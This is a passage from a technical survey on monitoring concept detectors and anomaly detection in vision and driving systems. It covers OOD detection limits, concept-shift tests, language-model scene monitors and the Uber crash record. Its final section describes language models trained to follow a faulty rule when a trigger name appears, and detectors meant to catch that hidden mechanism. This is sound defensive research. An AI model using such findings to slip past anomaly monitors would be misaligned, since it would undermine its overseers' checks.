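Part of that gap arises because no one can know in advance which features will matter. Limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by an average of over 10 percentage points. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the combinations that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on the others.

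Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks recognise images of textures as unfamiliar, but did not clearly help on the other two collections. This is expected because the logits are calculated from the features. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they get the same softmax score, the same Mahalanobis score and the same value for any combination of the two.

Developers can instead train a network to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images. This training improved detection in most tests with new categories, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A pedestrian detector trained this way might flag more strange objects but make more mistakes about people in snow.

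Ensembles and similar methods flag inputs for which the training data leave the answer uncertain. Adding ordinary training data reduces that uncertainty, even though a new kind of object remains just as unfamiliar. In one experiment, detection got worse as the researchers added data. This problem does not apply to the BEARS ensembles described earlier, which are meant to detect ambiguities in the rule itself.

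Modelling the inputs directly and flagging improbable ones does not always give the best detection, even with a perfect model. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same probability, so both are flagged equally, and the AUROC is about 0.86. Scoring larger numbers as more unfamiliar gives about 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar numbers will fall.

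Still, OOD detectors do catch many gross changes. In the lander, the best detectors separated noisy, missing or shifted readings from normal readings almost perfectly. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a detector of unfamiliar actions in policies that learn from recorded data. The detector's AUROC rises with the amount of noise added to the actions and reaches 1.0 at the highest noise level. An alarm for gross changes is useful because a failed camera or broken sensor is dangerous.

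Small changes are much harder to detect. Mittag and colleagues varied how much further the craft moved at each step, and the AUROC of the best detector for that fault fell from 0.927 at the strongest setting in the series to 0.608 at the weakest.

### When only the definition changes

In the earlier scooter example, a regulator widens the definition of "pedestrian" while the images stay the same. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test on unannotated images can detect such a change better than guessing.

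Let H₀ be the situation in which the old definition applies and H₁ the one in which the new definition applies. The correct labels differ, but the images come from the same distribution P(x) in both. A monitor receives n independent images without labels. The probability of receiving those particular images is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | H₀) = P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ) = P(x₁, …, xₙ | H₁)

The monitor then applies some test and reports either "revised" or "not revised". Since every set of images is equally probable in both situations, the test must report "revised" with the same probability, a, in both. It is wrong with probability a if the old definition still applies and with probability 1 − a if the new one does. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, the overall chance of error is

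½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

A cautious test that reports "revised" only 1% of the time gives few false alarms, but it misses 99% of revisions. A more sensitive test that reports "revised" 60% of the time still misses 40% of revisions, and it gives a false alarm in 60% of the cases where nothing has changed. If revisions are rare, always answering "not revised" will usually be correct, but that answer doesn't use any information from the images.

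The proof holds for any number of images and any test, however sophisticated, so neither more data nor a larger network would help. It also covers anything a program calculates from the images alone, including how often each concept fires.

This result holds only if the images stay the same. If the new rule led more people to ride on the pavement, a monitor could detect the extra scooters. It would give the same signal if scooters had become more popular, so someone would still have to check whether the definition had changed.

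Lamaakal and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from outside the images. Their method uses the text of the new definition, which explains what has changed, and a few images labelled under it, which show where the new boundary lies. A regulator publishes its definitions, so the main task is to make sure the people who maintain the detector hear about them. If annotators gradually change how they use a word, there may be no announcement, and developers would have to compare new annotations with old ones to detect the change.

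### What safety engineers ask of a detector

Safety engineers use OOD detectors for a more limited purpose than checking what a concept means. Before release, they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they have argued that a system is safe. An OOD detector should report when the system leaves this domain. Hodge and colleagues stress that the system may still operate safely outside it, but that the safety argument no longer applies. For example, the system may still recognise the pedestrian in snow, but if the developers measured its remapping table on clear days, the table is not evidence of how often it does so in snow.

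The review recommends measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than just "a robust OOD detector". For safety-critical systems, it gives more weight to missed alarms than to a high AUROC. False alarms also matter because they slow the system down and make operators distrust it. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images would cause about 1,800 false alarms an hour if each image counted separately. Passing 99.9% would reduce this to 36, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar images.

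Engineers also need to decide what happens after an alarm. The system might call a human operator or switch to a safe mode with reduced performance. The right response may depend on the cause, since a blurred road sign is a different problem from a sign the system has never seen. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time frames, because some changes can be instant, such as the lights failing in a warehouse, and others take weeks, such as plants growing around a farm robot.

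A detector also has to raise the alarm before the policy acts on the input. The review found that very few papers report their detectors' running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

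## Does watching the concept outputs show more than watching the inputs?

An out-of-distribution detector can flag an unfamiliar input, but it can't show which of the policy's concepts the change affects. *GSCLIP* (2022), which describes changes in data in ordinary language, criticises earlier monitors for reporting only whether a significant change has occurred. Concept-level monitoring compares each concept detector's outputs across many inputs, so an operator might learn that the outputs for "pedestrian" have shifted while those for "red light" have not.

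### Comparing two batches

The operator runs every detector on a batch of data like the training data, then on a batch from deployment. For each concept, a two-sample test checks whether both sets of outputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of outputs below each cutoff in the two batches and takes the largest gap. If 88% of "pedestrian" scores are below 0.5 in the first batch and 80% are in the second, the gap at that cutoff is 8 percentage points.

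Testing many concepts makes false alarms more likely. With five independent concepts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each concept is tested at the 1% level. Reaching that level takes a gap of about 7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs in each batch, or about 2 points with 10,000.

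Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, introduced this procedure as Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection. It reports a change if at least one concept has moved, then ranks the concepts by a shift score:

score of concept i = t_i / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k)

Here t_i is the test statistic for concept i, such as the largest gap, and k is the number of concepts. The scores always add up to 1, so they show each concept's share of the total change but not how large that change is. For example, the first concept scores 0.8 when the gaps are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. It gets the same score when they are 0.040, 0.005 and 0.005, even though gaps that small could easily be noise.

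A second version of the method rounds each output to a definite value and compares the counts with a chi-squared test. When nothing has changed, the test statistic averages about 39 for a concept with 40 possible values and 2 for a concept with three, so ranking concepts by the raw statistic would favour those with more values.

### What the method caught in toy images

Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on two sets of computer-generated pictures. dSprites contains white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position, and the classifier had to name the shape. 3dshapes contains coloured solids in a simple room, and the classifier had to identify the combination of shape and size. They altered the test images in various ways and tested for a change at the 5% significance level.

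One study compared monitoring concepts with monitoring only the final answers of an ordinary classifier, and with monitoring pixels compressed without using any labels. When the researchers changed the mix of object sizes in dSprites, concept monitoring detected the change. Monitoring the final answers missed it almost entirely, even with large batches, because a network trained to name shapes doesn't need to keep information about size. Monitoring compressed pixels was better than monitoring final answers at revealing changes in position, but it failed when the researchers removed many images of one shape.

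On these images, watching the concepts did show more than watching the inputs. But the researchers created what they call a "concept shift" by adding or removing images with a particular value, such as large objects. This changes how common the value is, not what the detector responds to. The "scale" detector was right on 100% of held-out images, and a different mix of sizes would not make it wrong. The experiment shows that the method can detect a change in the mix of images, but not that it can detect a change in a concept's meaning.

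### Evidence from medical images

Few studies have tested this exact procedure on realistic data. The closest evidence comes from medical classifiers. Their outputs also have names, such as "pneumonia", but these are final answers rather than concepts inside a policy.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) followed a classifier of 14 pathologies through the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital group, using 239,235 chest X-rays. A monitor that combined the classifier's outputs with compressed images detected the first wave, with some delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. An alarm can therefore correctly signal a change in the patients even if the classifier has not become worse at ranking them. The average may have hidden some harm, though, because scores for individual pathologies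 were more sensitive than the average to the changes the researchers simulated.

The monitor needed a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients, the monitor detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images per batch but detected nothing with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared outputs with image features more directly, on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Outputs were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but features were better when the images themselves changed. With 250 mammography exams, the output monitor caught 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while monitors using features from trained networks caught at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output monitor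 caught fewer than 5% of changes in the share of patients who were women.

The misses on chest X-rays are harmless if "pneumonia" works equally well for men and women. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on changes that could not matter. Their classifiers calculated five outputs z from 1,024 features h with a linear formula:

z = Wh + b

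If a change δ to the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so every output stays the same. With five outputs, the features can change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any output. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor of the features flagged all six, and a monitor of the outputs flagged none.

Badea and colleagues then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor flagged 97% of these changes and the output monitor flagged 52%. Changes in the average output probability best predicted how much accuracy the probabilities would lose, while feature changes did no better than assuming the average loss each time. But a feature monitor ranked best for predicting losses in AUROC. Both classifiers also scored below the researchers' preset minimum AUROC on these X-rays.

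These results favour monitoring both features and outputs. More changes are visible in the features, but many of those are irrelevant to the detectors, whereas monitoring outputs misses some changes and picks up only those that affect the outputs.

### Why a steady firing rate proves little

Output monitors have a more basic limit. Let π be the share of moments in which a pedestrian is present, h the share of those in which the detector fires (the hit rate), and a the false-alarm rate. The firing rate is

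f = π × h + (1 − π) × a

How often the pedestrian detector fires depends on both how common pedestrians are and what the detector responds to. The detector described earlier had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose the car later moves to darker streets with half as many pedestrians, where the detector recognizes only 60% of them and more often mistakes other things for people.

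| In 10,000 moments | At release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 8.7% |
| Pedestrians detected | 950 | 300 |
| Pedestrians missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 180 | about 827 |
| Firing rate | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Share of firings that are correct | 84% | 27% |

The detector now misses four times as many pedestrians, and most of its detections are false alarms, but a chart of its firing rate would stay flat at 11.3%. A road with no pedestrians and a false-alarm rate of 11.3% would produce the same firing rate.

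Both kinds of error do occur when data change. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, 2025) describes concept bottlenecks that fail on images from a new source because some useful concepts activate too weakly and some misleading ones activate when they should not. These are different concepts in the paper's account, so their activation rates might still change. The errors cancel out only if the same detector makes both kinds in the right proportion.

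Exact cancellation is less likely if the monitor compares all the detector's scores, not just how often it fires. For example, a pedestrian at night might score 0.6 instead of 0.95. But the distribution still combines scores from moments with and without pedestrians. If both sets of scores may have changed, unlabelled scores cannot show how much each changed.

Methods that estimate π from unlabelled outputs avoid this difficulty by assuming that the hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before. The formula then gives

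π = (f − a) / (h − a) = (11.3% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 10%

In the example, this estimate would reassure the operator that pedestrians were as common as ever, when their number had halved.

Roschewitz and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate of this kind as one step in distinguishing a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images themselves. They estimate the disease's frequency in the new data, resample the old data to match, and compare the image features again. They attribute the difference to disease frequency if it disappears, and conclude that the images themselves have changed if it remains. The method identified the cause correctly in 95% of trials with 1,000 images when only the frequency had changed, and in 89% of trials with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms) when only the mix of scanners or data sources had changed.

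On the darker streets, the procedure would probably report that the images had changed. That would be useful, but it would not tell the operator whether the "pedestrian" concept still worked. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that standard two-sample tests cannot directly test the relation between inputs and answers. Comparing the inputs separately for each answer would help distinguish the causes, but requires enough annotated cases of each answer. No firing rate would reveal a revised definition, as in the scooter example.

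An independent count of pedestrians would help even without annotated images. A firing is correct only when a pedestrian is present, so the share of correct firings cannot exceed π / f. If street sensors show pedestrians present in 5% of moments and the detector fires in 11.3%, at most 44% of its firings can be correct. The operator would know that something was wrong, but not that the true figure was 27%.

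### The alarm uses the detector's own vocabulary

When a concept monitor raises an alarm, the concept it flags may be misleading. Wijaya and colleagues added random noise to the dSprites images, which doesn't change any object's size or angle. The outputs for all the concepts shifted, and those for "scale" and "rotation" shifted most. An operator who took this literally would look for objects of unusual sizes at unusual angles, when the problem was image quality.

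The "rotation" detector was right on only 52% of held-out images even before anything changed, compared with 87% or more for every other concept in dSprites. That is far better than guessing among 40 angles, but with so many errors, a change in something other than rotation could easily alter which ones it makes. The "scale" detector had been right on every clean image, so high accuracy before release does not guarantee a reliable diagnosis afterwards.

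The name of the concept that changes most sometimes helps identify what changed in the images. Shifting the dSprites images sideways or up and down changed the outputs for the two position concepts most, and rotating the 3dshapes images changed the output for "orientation" most. In these cases, the list included a concept for the change, and the detector for that concept still worked. If the list has no concept for fog or a new disease, a monitor can detect it only through its effects on other concepts.

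### Concepts defined by text

One way to get a longer list of concepts is to define them in words instead of annotating images. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts both into vectors. The similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "indoors" serves as the score for that concept.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended this to other vision models by training a single linear layer that converts their features into CLIP's. They found that scores for the concept "indoors" were significantly higher in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, than in ImageNet. They suggest keeping a bank of such concepts and automatically flagging any whose scores change over a stream of data.

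*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) tested text-defined concepts against known trends in a set of photographs. SpLiCE describes each image as a combination of a few concepts from a vocabulary of 15,000 common words and phrases. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights for "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year. The weights have no meaningful unit, so they can show that yellow cars became more or less common, but not what percentage of cars were yellow.

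Text-defined concepts can also reveal a correlation that is present in the training data but not in later data. Bhalla and colleagues examined Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show land birds against land backgrounds and water birds against water backgrounds. In the training images, "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds, a ratio of 28 to 1. In the test images, the weights were 0.010 and 0.008. This change would give a developer good reason to check whether the classifier relies on the bird or the bamboo.

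However, nobody has annotated images to establish what these detectors respond to. When Moayeri and colleagues compared 28 text-defined attributes with existing annotations, the AUROC was 0.8, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. SpLiCE listed "doll" among the main concepts for ImageNet's kimono photographs, although all the photographs showed real people.

Negation is a particular problem because CLIP gives a concept and its negation similar vectors. Bhalla and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 between the vectors for a concept and for the same concept with "not" in front, where 1 means identical direction. Centring the vectors, as SpLiCE does, reduced this only to 0.61, so an operator can't rely on "not a pedestrian" to work as the opposite of "pedestrian".

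### Adapting to the new data without annotations

Once a monitor has found a change, developers may want the system to adjust itself. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, identify three ways in which a concept bottleneck can fail on new data:

- Non-robust detectors: noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the things the concepts name are the same.
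- A non-robust classifier: the concepts in the images really have changed, and the final stage draws the wrong conclusion from them.
- An incomplete concept set: the list lacks something that the final stage would need in both the old and the new data.

Their method, CONDA, has a step for each. It works with foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, and calculates each concept score by comparing an image's features with a concept vector. The new images have no labels, so CONDA first guesses each image's class by making two predictions directly from the foundation model's features and keeping the more confident one. One prediction uses no task-specific training, and the other comes from a linear classifier trained on the old data.

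The first step adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores in each guessed class resemble those for the same class in training. It minimises

log(distance to own class / average distance to other classes) + λ × (change in concept vectors)²

where a larger λ keeps the vectors closer to their original values. The next step retrains the final stage to predict the guessed classes from the adjusted concepts. The last adds a few new concept vectors, usually five, and a program searches for words that describe them.

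The table shows average accuracy across classes for two kinds of bottleneck. One uses named concepts, and the other learns unnamed concepts to maximise accuracy.

| New data | Named concepts, before | Named concepts, after | Unnamed concepts, before | Unnamed concepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on the opposite background | 32% | 61% | 45% | 61% |
| Cats and dogs in front of shelves | 84% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
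| Everyday objects with noise, blur and similar faults | 83% | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 90% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

The largest gain, on birds, is less impressive because random guessing between two classes would give 50%. The guessed labels were the main obstacle, since the named-concept version reached 95% when it used the true classes instead. Poor guesses can also reduce accuracy. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the pictures of cats and dogs, the first two steps together lowered accuracy from 89% to 68%.

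### Can adaptation change what a concept means?

CONDA's alignment step changes the concept detectors without using concept annotations to keep each one matched to its name. In the bird experiment, the training images always showed water birds on water, so a "water" detector would have scored high for that class. The new images always showed water birds on land. If the alignment step made each class's scores match those from training, the "water" detector would score high for a water bird standing in a forest, because it would have come to mean "water bird" while keeping its old name.

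Choi and colleagues found that when they used only the alignment step on the bird data and set λ below 1, accuracy on the worse of the two classes dropped almost to zero. Setting λ to 10 kept the vectors close to where they started, which nearly preserved the original accuracy. The full method was much less sensitive to λ. But they were measuring class accuracy, and finding out what "water" had come to mean would require a comparison with concept annotations.

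The same step helped on noisy images, and for one kind of bottleneck it worked better alone than all three steps together. Noise changes the scores without changing what is in the picture, so moving the scores back may restore their original meaning. Whether alignment repairs or corrupts a concept therefore depends on whether the concept's presence has actually changed, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

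Simpler corrections carry the same risk. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) recalibrate a classifier's predictions without annotations after a hospital changes its scanners or software. Roschewitz and colleagues warned the following year that such corrections fail when the frequency of the disease has changed.

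If pedestrians become half as common and the pedestrian detector works as before, its firing rate falls from 11.3% to 6.65%. An operator who lowers the threshold until it fires 11.3% of the time again would make a working detector worse. Even if it then catches every pedestrian, pedestrians account for only 5 of those 11.3 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate must have risen from 2% to at least 6.6%.

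Hospitals do adjust thresholds this way, sometimes for good reasons. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which the AI initially recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another. Both rates were above target, so the researchers changed the thresholds after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in an earlier study on past cases, but AUROC depends only on how the system ranks cases, so it doesn't test the new thresholds. Recall rates varied so much from week to week that the researchers considered drift hard to detect.

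A more cautious approach is to leave the detectors unchanged and update only the final stage. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) does this for clinical predictions, keeping a fixed concept vocabulary while the relation between concepts and outcomes changes. In CONDA's results, retraining only the final stage did about as well as the full method, and sometimes better, when the concepts in the images had really changed. But retraining the final stage would not repair a detector that fog or blur had broken. The final stage might learn to compensate for the faulty concept, so that the system's answers improved while the operator's display stayed wrong.

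## Can a second check tell that a detector fired on the wrong thing?

Monitoring a concept's outputs over thousands of inputs cannot show whether a single firing is right. When a car detects a stop sign, for example, the check has to determine whether that specific detection is correct.

Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. When one met a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such situations semantic anomalies, in which familiar objects mislead the system because they appear in an unusual combination.

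The detector identifies the shape correctly in both scenes, but whether it is right about the concept depends on how the concept was annotated. BDD100K, a widely used driving-image dataset, doesn't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore. By that standard, the detector makes no error on the truck, and the fault lies in how the policy uses the concept. If "traffic light" is meant to cover only lights that control traffic, this detection is a false alarm. In either case, the car needs something that takes the surroundings into account.

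### Asking a language model about the scene

Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 20 ordinary drives past stop signs or traffic lights, 16 with a stop sign on a billboard or poster, 18 with a traffic light on a truck, and 15 with a strange object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The misleading objects made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, including the middle of intersections.

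Twice a second, the object detector OWL-ViT converted the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions, such as "near the road". An early OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, received the list and reasoned step by step about whether anything on it could cause an error or unsafe behaviour. The researchers then repeated the test with true descriptions from the simulator.

| | OWL-ViT's descriptions | True descriptions |
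|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards detected | 94% | 100% |
| Traffic lights on trucks detected | 84% | 100% |
| Strange objects detected | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms on ordinary stop sign drives | 9% | 3% |
| False alarms on ordinary traffic light drives | 46% | 15% |
| False alarms, all drives | 22% | 8% |

The detection rates look better than they are because the researchers counted a detection if the monitor raised even one alert while the anomaly was in view, but counted false alarms separately for each observation. In the drives with anomalies, the monitor gave false alarms on 12% of the observations that showed nothing odd. Random alerts at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. With true descriptions, the monitor did much better than random alerts would. Its false-alarm rate in those drives was 5%, and it caught every anomaly. Random alerts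 at that rate would catch only 40% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds.

Most of the errors therefore came from the descriptions, not the reasoning. In one case, OWL-ViT described a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. If the monitor could overrule the car, this mistake might make the car drive through the junction without stopping.

Descriptions also leave out details, such as how similar two colours look. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble a block or bowl, and 16% of those that looked different. But it did not flag a light brown fedora next to an orange bowl, because the colour names were different even though the colours looked similar in the image.

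### A fast comparison before slow reasoning

A language model that reasons step by step may answer too late. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measured an average wait of 18.9 seconds for GPT-4, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 380 metres. They first use a fast check to detect whether the scene is unlike anything in the robot's past observations. If it is, a slower model reasons about whether the scene is dangerous.

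The fast stage converts each scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together. It compares the current embedding e with stored embeddings eᵢ from drives that went well:

s(e) = −max_i (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Developers again set the threshold so that 95% of familiar scenes pass, here by scoring each stored scene against all the others. For example, if 95% of stored scenes have a similarity above 0.90 to their closest match, the threshold is −0.90. A new scene with a similarity of 0.84 to its closest match scores −0.84, which is above the threshold and sets off the alarm.

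On the same driving scenes, embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, detected 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. Computing each embedding took about a third of a second. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, detected 89% with 10% false alarms when it reasoned step by step. However, Mistral received true scene descriptions, which a real car would not have.

The slower stage matters because most new things are harmless. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast alarm, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. While the drone waits for the language model's answer, its planner keeps it on a path from which it can still reach every emergency landing site. In 500 simulated flights, this planner always reached the site the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay did so 23% of the time.

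Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, removed the verbal description. Their method divides the image into objects, computes a visual embedding for each, and finds the closest match in images from ordinary drives. They compared it with GPT-4o and scored every frame separately.

| Anomaly | GPT-4o: detected | GPT-4o: false alarms | Object embeddings: detected | Object embeddings: false alarms |
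|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light on a truck | 30% | 6% | 54% | 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Strange object | 62% | 8% | 37% | 18% |

GPT-4o usually classified the billboards as normal. These rates are so far below those for GPT-4V that differences in prompts and scoring probably matter as much as the model. The embeddings did little better on billboards, and a simpler version that compared image patches instead of whole objects detected 4% of them with 33% false alarms. That version mostly responded to visual novelty. In some of the truck scenes, it flagged only the truck and not the traffic light it was carrying. The truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which didn't appear in the ordinary drives, so the detector might not have flagged a familiar truck with the same cargo.

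### Tests with newer models

All of those language models are now old. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model that accepts video. They also changed the monitor's task to judging whether the car's action suits the scene, since a stop sign on a billboard is harmless if the car drives past it.

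The model receives a clip without its last 2.5 seconds and chooses whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with what the car did. Hiding the ending prevents the model from treating whatever the car did as correct. This seems worthwhile, since another model, InternVL3.5, gave the expected action on 22 of 72 clips when the ending was hidden and on 39 when it received the whole clip.

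The researchers used 235 computer-generated clips of scenes such as traffic lights carried as cargo, stop symbols on clothing, and murals painted to look like roads.

| | One question about the whole clip | Expected action first, then comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions detected | 54% | 77% |
| False alarms | 7% | 12% |
| All clips judged correctly | 74% | 83% |

In a variant where people marked the best moment to end each clip, the monitor caught 93% of unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 48% of failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. Half of that variant's 42 errors came from one group of mural scenes, on which the simpler method did better. The 235 clips cover only 15 groups of scenes, so a different selection could change the results considerably.

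The prompt also included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from depictions of them. This helps with billboards because the developers already knew about them, but there is less reason to expect the check to work on a kind of confusion nobody has thought of. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip, which is too slow for decisions during a drive, though it could be used for review afterward.

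More capable models may do better, but a model that reasons well can still fail at simple visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of the leading models as of July 2026 on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. People solved 96% of them. GPT-5.5 solved 11%, and Claude Fable 5, which scores highly on reasoning and coding, solved 4%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy. Neither test includes billboards in traffic, so the scores don't tell us a driving monitor's error rate.

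### A real object does not change its kind

Another check takes less compute and doesn't use a language model: compare the detector's labels for the same object across frames. A pedestrian in one frame is still a pedestrian in the next, so if the label keeps changing, at least some of the labels are wrong.

An Uber test car produced such a sequence on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, before it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded.

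| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
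| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for 5.6 seconds, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the design, whose "pedestrian" concept was too narrow to include people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing labels did further damage because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It then treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would follow the lane, as a bicycle normally would. Several seconds of measurements showed a person moving steadily across the road, but the system restarted its tracking history with each new label.

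When the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

A simple rule could instead have used the inconsistency by making the car brake after two label changes within two seconds. The second change came 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away, and braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. But such a rule is easy to design after the event. The NTSB's record of one crash doesn't show how often labels changed for harmless objects, and a car that braked every time might be unusable. Slowing down gently, or keeping the object's history, would be less disruptive.

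Uber later changed the software to keep the history. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the new version and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That version contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history helped.

Checking for consistency over time can't catch an error that stays the same, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard that looks like a stop sign in every frame. The truck's cargo also keeps its traffic light label, but it moves along the road, which a working traffic light doesn't, so a check on position could catch it. For the billboard, the car could check a map. Uber's maps already recorded signs and signals, and a stop sign that isn't on the map is suspect, although it might be a real one that workers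 put up that morning.

### Did the output come about in the usual way?

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines the network, whereas the checks so far examine the scene. It tests whether an output was produced by the same internal process as outputs on trusted data. In principle, this could catch a detector that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, without anyone having to guess the reason.

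Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models for testing this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Bob's "contradiction" therefore refers to the wrong thing, although the answer is often right. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

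With just two names, however, a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with the other names. Detection became harder on most tasks.

| AUROC | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
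|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | Faulty rule not learned | Faulty rule not learned |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked well on every task, and on the reviews the average detector was no better than guessing. The figures in the "best" columns are higher than developers should expect in practice, because picking the best detector requires labelled anomalies, which developers wouldn't have for a fault they don't know about.

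The detectors did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer as when it didn't. One detector's AUROC on Mistral was 0.84 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. So these methods can flag a faulty route before it causes an error, which an accuracy test can't do. But they may be responding partly to the kind of name in the prompt.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid reading the internal activity at all. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record the loss each time, which is higher when the altered network gives a lower probability to the original output. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The score is

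score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

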